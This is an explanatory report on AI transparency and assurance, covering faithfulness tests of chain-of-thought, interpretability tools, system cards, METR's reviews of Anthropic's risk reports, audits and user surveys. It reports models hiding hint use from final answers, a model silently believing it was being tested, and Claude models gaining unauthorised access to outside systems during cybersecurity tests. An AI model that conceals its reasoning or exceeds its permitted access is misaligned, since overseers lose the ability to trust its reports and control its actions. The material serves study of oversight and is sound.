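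DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The test may make models look less faithful than they are. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, not because of a hint the model should have acknowledged. This problem matters most for the claim about an earlier conversation, which changed only about 11 per cent of answers.

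Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes the models as suppressing what they know, but the final answers may be too short to mention the hint. Either way, the loan officer is misinformed if she sees only her assistant's final answer.

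### Predicting what a model will do next

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores hints has nothing to acknowledge. The models Young tested still followed between 20 and 45 per cent of hints on average. Mayne and colleagues also propose a test that does not depend on misleading the model. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

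They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case, which usually differed in one or two facts. They did this once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

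If observers were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the gain would be 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped on average. Explanations helped most with medical judgments about diabetes (43 per cent) and least with moral dilemmas (6 per cent).

Much of this benefit may come from general good sense. Observers did almost as well when the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer (Claude instead of GPT, for example). For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. The other four families showed smaller differences. Mayne and colleagues take these differences as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.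 That seems right, but this knowledge accounts for only about a twentieth to an eighth of the gain.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

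The observers in that study were models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people. How much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions, so a single figure for how faithful a model's explanations are would be misleading.

Some explanations are easy to test one at a time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models what change to an input would reverse their answer, then makes that change and checks whether the answer reverses. A bank could run the same test before it tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt.

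### Reading a model's internal activity

All these tests use only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the model. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. The activations contain information that may never appear in the model's output, but people cannot read them directly.

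For years, researchers hoped to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts and tracing how they interact, but this has proved difficult. Anthropic said one such method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short, simple prompts. People needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words, and a chain of thought can run to thousands. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from such ambitious attempts to more immediate problems.

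Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more tractable than producing a full explanation. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

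Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A leading translation method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both parts for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

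Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The researchers found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed these findings by other means. The findings are useful for judging how much we can conclude from a safety test.

The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth. A description that misnames an applicant's employer might still allow a good reconstruction if it conveys that the text is about a salaried worker. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported claims increase as training continues. They slowed this increase by training the system on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, instead of a single best guess.

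Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could show that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Their improvements raised scores on these tests and reduced false claims. Every score rose early in training, but some fell as training continued.

A tool might also ignore the activation and simply paraphrase the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The word appeared in the tool's descriptions at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions examined in the text. If the word never appeared in the text, the tool could not have copied it, but it might have inferred it from the hints.

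If positions were independent, an auditor who read 20 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the secret word at least once, even at the lowest rate. Some of the other descriptions would make false claims, so she would need another way to check which were true.

### What an explanation can establish

An explanation is most useful as a clue that someone can follow up. Suppose the bank's letter tells an applicant that her low income counted most against her, but she earns £28,000. The officer compares her file with her payslip and finds that the software recorded £2,800. The officer corrects the figure and runs the application again. It doesn't matter much whether the explanation accurately described the model's reasoning, because the officer can confirm the error from the payslip and see from the new score whether it affected the result.

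The same letter gives the applicant something specific to challenge on appeal, because she can dispute a reason that is false, out of date or irrelevant. But if the model refused her because of her postcode and the letter mentions only her income, she may spend months correcting something that didn't affect the decision.

An explanation can also help check whether a model follows a known rule. Suppose the bank prohibits the use of marital status in scoring, but LIME lists it as an influence. The officer can change only the marital status on the application and run it again. If the score changes each time she repeats this test, that one application is enough to show that the model breaks the rule. An explanation that omits marital status is much weaker evidence that the model follows the rule, because LIME may have missed it or the model may use something closely related, such as a joint bank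 account.

An explanation of a single decision cannot show that a model is accurate or fair. A bank's model might really have refused an applicant because of her short credit history, but be wrong about whether people with short credit histories repay. The bank can learn whether the model is right only from repayment records. Refused applicants in two ethnic groups might also receive identical, truthful explanations while the model wrongly refuses twice as many people in one group as in the other.

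An explanation also gives little information about how a model will behave on other inputs. LIME's formula describes the model only for applications similar to the one being explained, and a description of an activation covers only one point in one text. Even if the bank finds all of a hundred explanations for salaried applicants sensible, it still has to test the model on self-employed applicants before using it for them.

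## What do developers' reports and outside checks establish?

A developer's report shows what the company is willing to state publicly about its system. Outside checks can show whether some of those statements are true, depending on what the checkers saw and what they could publish. Few applicants or loan officers will read either, so most people have to decide whose summary to rely on.

### Disclosure to people who cannot assess it

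Suppose the supplier of the loan model publishes a 200-page report on its tests, its training methods and the faults it knows about. An applicant could download it, but she would need statistical training and a lot of free time to judge whether the tests were good.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill describes this problem in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing about companies in general. She argues that transparency only puts material in the public domain. This gives organisations some incentive to meet standards, but people with less time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess the material. She also thinks it is foolish to aim simply for more trust. The clients of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors for almost two decades, already trusted him too much. They needed a way to judge whether he was honest, competent and reliable.

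In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that institutions should account for themselves to people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. Most of us already depend on such people, as savers do when they rely on an auditor to check their bank's books. If O'Neill is right, the supplier's report matters mainly to a few expert readers, and the applicant has to judge those readers instead of the report. That is easier because the applicant can ask who pays them and whether they have ever found fault with anyone.

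O'Neill also worried that people who must explain themselves in public will give misleading reasons. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *On "Transparency is Surveillance"* that, worse, experts may stop acting on any reason the public could not follow. His main example is Charity Navigator, which for years ranked charities largely by the share of donations that reached the people they served. This made sense to donors, but charities spent less on staff and infrastructure to improve their ranking, and beyond a certain point the cuts made them worse at their work.

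AI developers could react to public scrutiny in the same way. A researcher who has read thousands of a model's conversations may sense that it has become evasive without a number to prove it. If her company has to justify every decision to outsiders, she may spend her time on a benchmark score instead of the evasiveness.

Nguyen still values transparency and recommends it where the stakes are high and corruption is likely, because judgments that nobody has to explain can rest on hidden bias as well as on expertise. The distortion he describes comes from experts explaining themselves to non-experts, so it should be smaller when the audience is other experts.

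Expert judgment can also prove weaker than it looks when someone asks for the reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

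### What a system card contains

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. It grew out of the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document giving a model's intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. System cards for the leading language models are much longer. They usually describe the training data in general terms and give benchmark scores. They also report tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computers, and tests of the model's conduct, such as whether it deceives users. Most explain what safeguards the developer added and why it decided to release the model.

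The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results in a system card. Outsiders can check the card's specific claims, and the company is accountable for any that turn out to be false. But the card cannot show that the company chose the right tests, and it describes the model at release, not the product that a bank later builds with it.

Companies sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report that Anthropic itself published in August 2026. The filters were supposed to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and the contractor chats went without them for eleven months. An admission like this makes the rest of a report more believable, but readers still cannot tell which other faults the company left out or never found.

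### Scoring companies on what they disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models out of 100 on how much they disclose about the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The table compares the three editions.

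| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public material |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote reports for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports, and the researchers searched for material on the other six |

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of the decline, because the 2025 edition also changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The new companies don't fully explain the fall, since Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. But a company could lose points because the questions got harder, even if it still disclosed everything it had before. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped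 disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index measures disclosure, not safety or reliability. A company that published poor test results in full would still earn the points for publishing them. The scores partly reflect effort, because companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were the most open, perhaps because business customers ask for documents before they buy.

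The most useful findings for judging reliability concern tests. Companies publish many results, but often with too little detail to repeat the work, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. If the loan model's supplier also failed to disclose this, the bank could not tell whether a high accuracy figure came from testing the model on applications it had already seen in training.

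### From a statement to evidence

Suppose the supplier says its model refuses fewer than one in ten applicants who would repay. The table lists five kinds of support for this claim that the bank could ask for.

| Support for the claim | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's written statement | The supplier cannot later deny having made the claim | The claim may be false |
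| A test that others can repeat | Invented results and faulty arithmetic | The test cases may not resemble the bank's applicants |
| Outside testers with limited access | A test made up only of questions the supplier likes | The testers may have had too little time, or a different version of the model |
| Auditors with deep access | A claim that the supplier's own records plainly contradict | The supplier may not have recorded the problem, or may stop the auditors from publishing it |
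| Records of incidents in use | Frequent failures of a kind that people notice and report | Other failures may go unnoticed |

Incident records would help least with this particular claim, because the bank does not learn which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Outsiders can test a model most freely when they can download it, because they then have a fixed copy and need nobody's permission. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement. Most of its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships, in which a tester can depend on the company for early access and time. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)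 that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a review published in October 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from its models but rejected much of its case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other dangers, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February. Its argument consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

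Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well.

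That difference affects how long the conclusion holds. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, misaligned, and able to get past the safeguards. The invented figures below show how two people can agree about today's model but disagree about the next one.

| | Relies on good training | Relies on limited ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 10% | 0.25% |
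| Chance that it is misaligned | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 50% | 80% |
| **Risk from this model** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| **Risk if the next model is certainly capable enough** | **1%** | **40%** |

A reader who sees only that the reviewer agreed would miss this. Models are quickly becoming more capable, so a conclusion that depends on their limits needs rechecking with each release.

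Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods always gave a "low" rating when the risk was low, and gave the same rating 90 per cent of the time when it was high, the rating would reduce her estimate only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.80), or about 18 per cent.

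The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and only someone with access to the rest of the report could correct it.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions. The published criticism suggests that Anthropic did not abuse its veto in this case, but under terms like these the public sees only the reviews that a company allows.

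METR's earlier review, of Anthropic's February argument about automated research, was also mixed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

### Deep access and redactions

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would examine that information and publish their reasoned conclusions, much as O'Neill proposed.

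The first results appeared in November. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

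METR's access to Anthropic's private report showed how much a carefully worded public statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

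METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

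Some audits involve less secrecy. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies would escape control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Whether auditors are independent

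Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

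Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a government bank supervisor. Banks cannot dismiss their supervisors, but Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave. The charge that METR is too close to the company is less convincing, because METR publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October. Those criticisms show some independence, though outsiders cannot know whether METR softened others. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting the financial requirement than the operational one, because it could not write these reviews without Anthropic's cooperation.

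Most commercial auditors have a plainer conflict of interest, because the company they judge chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so the effect of the payment alone is unclear. Misalignment is also much harder to measure than factory smoke, so a dishonest auditor of AI systems could more easily excuse a false report.

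### What incident records can miss

Incident records show what a system did outside a test, but only if someone notices the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

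Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of these incidents. It found the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for an outside check revealed a gap before the check began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

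The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a very small sample. A search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so at 95 per cent confidence we cannot rule out that the search misses about half of all incidents. The four incidents also shared a cause, and the search might be worse at finding incidents unlike them. Anthropic could better measure how many incidents the search misses by planting a few hundred varied, fake ones among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

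### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. Suppose the bank wants to show that its file-checking agent will not leak applicants' data. That claim might rest on three others: the agent cannot send anything outside the bank, a monitor stops attempts to get around this restriction, and staff can shut the agent down within a minute. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of an attempted break-in.

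This format makes it easier to find the weak point. A critic can accept the evidence about the shutdown but still ask who tested the monitor. The format also shows how doubts add up. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95 per cent likely, the whole argument has only about a 77 per cent chance of holding (0.95⁵). Adding separate safeguards makes a leak less likely, because all of them would have to fail.

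In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before staff start using a research model, and another before the model is released. This should prevent the company from releasing a model without a written explanation of why it is safe. Any of the claims in a safety case could still be false, and outsiders can challenge only the cases they can read.

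A safety case can miss real dangers when people write it to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and that this assumption had undermined the work. An independent adviser had taken part but had not prevented this.

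### Levels of assurance and certificates

An "audit" can be a week of reading documents or a year inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish them. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time and trust much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify its claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. METR's October review, which relied on Anthropic's own account, would rank near the bottom of such a scale, and its November assessment would rank higher. A level describes how thoroughly the auditors checked, but a company could pass a thorough audit of a trivial claim, so readers also need to know what the audit covered.

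A certificate is a much shorter summary. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks, for example, that the organisation has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and corrects problems it finds. If the loan model's supplier holds this certificate, the bank can be fairly sure that the supplier has such procedures and that an outside certifier has examined them.

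The certificate does not show that the model works. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so two suppliers could follow the same procedures and sell models of which one judges 95 per cent of applicants correctly and the other 70 per cent. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's offices or products. The supplier usually chooses and pays the certifier, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors.

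### Proving something about a hidden model

An auditor who wants to check the loan model for discrimination has to know that the model she tests is the one the bank uses. The supplier may refuse to hand it over for fear that someone will copy it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, can help with both problems:

1. The supplier computes a short code from the model and publishes it. The code does not reveal the model, but the supplier cannot later pass off a different model under the same code.
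2. The auditor chooses the test cases.
3. The supplier runs the model on them and produces a proof that the model behind the published code gave these results.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.
5. When the bank uses the model, it can demand the same kind of proof for real decisions.

The supplier must publish the code before it sees the test cases, because otherwise it could build a model to pass them. In the last step, the bank needs proofs for only a random sample of applicants. Suppose the supplier secretly uses a different model for 5 per cent of applicants. If the bank waits until the decisions are made and then demands proofs for 60 of them chosen at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one that the supplier cannot prove.

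Chhavi Yadav and colleagues built a system of this kind, *FairProof* (2024), which certifies a form of fairness for a small neural network while keeping the network secret. Such proofs take far more computing power than running the model, so they are more practical for a loan model than for a large language model.

A valid proof rules out a swapped model and invented results, even if the supplier is dishonest and pays for the whole exercise. It cannot show that the test was sensible or used a suitable measure of fairness. The proof also does not cover facts outside the calculation. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the supplier can prove only that the correct model processed the mistyped figure.

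## What do different groups need before they trust an AI system?

Each group needs different evidence because each has a different decision to make. Users, developers and policymakers largely agree about what transparency is for, but ordinary users say they get much less of it. European law now requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but most requirements to tell a bank how well a model works will not start until December 2027.

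### A decision for each group

A regulator can work with raw test results, but an applicant wants to know whether an appeal is worth her time.

| Group | Decision | Useful evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to act on an answer | Sources they can open, and stated confidence that is lower for wrong answers | Believing an answer because it is long, fluent or flattering |
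| Professionals | Whether to overrule a recommendation | A record of where the model fails, and the facts behind each recommendation | Deferring to the model, or giving up on it after one error |
| Decision subjects | Whether to contest a decision | The facts and reasons that counted, and a person who can change the result | Accepting a wrong decision, or disputing something that made no difference |
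| Deployers | Whether to buy a system | Test results for people like their own customers, group by group | Relying on an overall accuracy figure or a certificate |
| Developers | Where to fix a system | Individual failures, with a record of what the system did | Improving a test score and leaving the fault in place |
| Regulators | Whether to permit a system | Full records, and tests they can repeat | Approving the paperwork without testing the system |

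These groups depend on one another. An applicant can contest a wrong income figure only if the loan officer can see which figure the model used, and the officer can see it only if the bank asked for that feature when it bought the software.

### Whether to act on an answer

Smith and colleagues made the most direct comparison of several groups by surveying 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 about generative AI, which produces text or images. The respondents were 250 end-users, 94 "builders" who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers who work on AI regulation or advise on it.

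When asked which two things mattered most in an AI tool, builders, end-users and policymakers all most often chose accurate output and protection of their personal data. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a tool works, and policymakers were more likely than the other two groups to want to know whether AI had produced something.

Participants also rated the importance of 13 transparency features, such as source citations and independent audits, and said whether their AI tool had each one. For each feature, Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said their tool had it.

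| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the features | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the average gaps as 35, 17 and 22 points, but the pattern is the same. The groups value the features about equally but differ in how many they think they have.

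Statements of how confident the AI is in an answer had a gap of 55 points among end-users, 29 among builders and 30 among policymakers. Information about training data and system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, also had large gaps in all three groups. The gap for source citations was only 4 points among policymakers, and the gap for privacy information was 7 points among builders. The smallest gap among end-users was 20 points, for statements of what a system should and should not be used for.

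Even when the gap is zero, some people may lack a feature they consider important. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5, its importance would be 75. If 75 per cent of them had it, the gap would be zero, although a quarter would still lack it. The calculation also leaves out people who did not know whether a feature was available, such as the 121 of the 400 who did not know whether their tool had been independently audited.

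Some of the missing features already exist, but many end-users do not know about them. Anyone can download the system cards of the leading models, yet only 29 per cent of end-users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73 per cent of builders and 68 per cent of policymakers. End-users who knew about them also found them less useful than builders did.

Smith and colleagues attribute this pattern to power, because builders have the most influence over what companies disclose and in what form. The survey results are consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that builders know where to look and use versions of the tools that show them more.

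### How the task changes what people want

Smith and colleagues then asked participants to imagine using a chatbot and to rank the kinds of information they would find most useful. Everyone began with a question about where the magnetic north pole is. Participants most often placed explanations in their top three (74 per cent), followed by sources (64 per cent) and confidence (48 per cent).

End-users next imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours. The share who placed usage limits in their top three rose from 12 to 44 per cent. Higher stakes probably explain some of the rise, but the researchers also changed the wording of the sample statement, and participants may have preferred the second version because it was better advice. The first version said that the system was only for "educational study support", which is little help to someone asking about the pole. The second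 advised people to consult a medical professional.

The rankings show what people want, which is not always what helps them. Explanations ranked first for the easy question and second for the headache question, but most experiments find that explanations alone do little to help people reject wrong answers. There is better evidence that sources and confidence levels help, provided that people can check the sources and that the model's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong.

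The sample limits how far these findings extend. Smith and colleagues found 290 participants through an online recruitment service and 110 through their own professional networks, which supplied most of the policymakers. About two-thirds were under 35, and 68 per cent lived in the United States or South Africa. Only 56 participants were policymakers, so even if the sample were random, the 49 per cent of them who said practice reflected their needs very well would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The survey therefore cannot show that policymakers are worse served than builders. All the end-users already used generative AI, so the survey did not include people who avoid it or people who encounter AI only when an organisation uses it to make decisions about them.

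### Whether to overrule a recommendation

A professional has to compare the model's ability with her own. Suppose the loan model judges 80 per cent of applicants correctly, a new officer 70 per cent and an experienced one 90 per cent. The new officer should usually follow the model unless she has found a specific mistake, while the experienced officer should usually trust herself but needs to know in which cases the model does better than she does.

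Novices tend to rely on AI too much because they are worse at noticing its errors, while experts may rely on it too little, according to research reviewed by Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026). In one study they cite, *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In another, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced clinicians gained most from good AI support, but that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

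A bank could therefore prepare new and experienced officers differently. New officers need practice at spotting the model's typical errors, while experienced officers need to see cases that they got wrong and the model got right. Such cases are hard to identify among refused applicants, who leave no repayment record.

Professionals also need to keep the skills that let them disagree with an AI system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, before and after their clinics began using AI to find growths. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth (an adenoma) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study did not assign AI at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. If AI caused the fall, a hospital could have fewer and fewer doctors able to act on information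 about its model, even if that information is excellent.

### Whether to contest a decision

Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, asking participants what they would need before accepting AI in a hospital. The panel included 11 health professionals, four software developers, three medical students and six patients, parents or carers. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session.

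In the second workshop, participants classed 26 possible requirements as essential, useful or accessory. 84 per cent considered the ability to request human review of an automated decision essential, and none considered it accessory. The next three requirements, each essential to 68 per cent, were explaining the factors behind a decision, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence. Only 4 per cent considered information about environmental impact essential. These percentages are all consistent with a session of 25 people, in which case 84 per cent would be 21 people.

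Participants then considered five uses of AI and rated, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need to accept each one. The average rose from about 6.5 for a public chatbot that answers questions about symptoms to more than 7.7 for a system that recommends treatment. The uses in between were a tool that summarises documents for clinicians, a system that decides which patients are seen first, and one that proposes a diagnosis. Participants thought deciding who is seen first carried the most risk, but they wanted more transparency for diagnosis and treatment. Bjelogrlic and colleagues suggest that the transparency people require depends more on the consequences for the patient than on the immediate risk.

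The researchers gave participants a briefing of up to 20 minutes on how explanation tools work and where they fail, then had them rate the same five uses again. The average rating for each use changed by no more than 0.25 points, while individual ratings typically differed from one another by 2 to 4 points. The briefing neither reassured people nor changed what they asked for. Longer training might have a different effect, and people who rate the same thing twice may repeat their first answers.

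These views come from a small panel of volunteers at one hospital, and everyone who answered its first questionnaire had already used AI. The researchers deliberately put patients and staff in the same groups, so the pooled ratings cannot show whether patients want more than clinicians do. The two may well differ, because a clinician sees a model's advice on hundreds of patients and can learn when to doubt it, whereas a patient usually sees one decision. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosis.

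The strong demand for human review contrasts with the survey by Smith and colleagues, where only 8 per cent of end-users put a way to request a review among their three most useful features for the headache question. The situations differ in that someone can ignore a chatbot's answer about her headache, but has to wait if a hospital decides to see other patients first.

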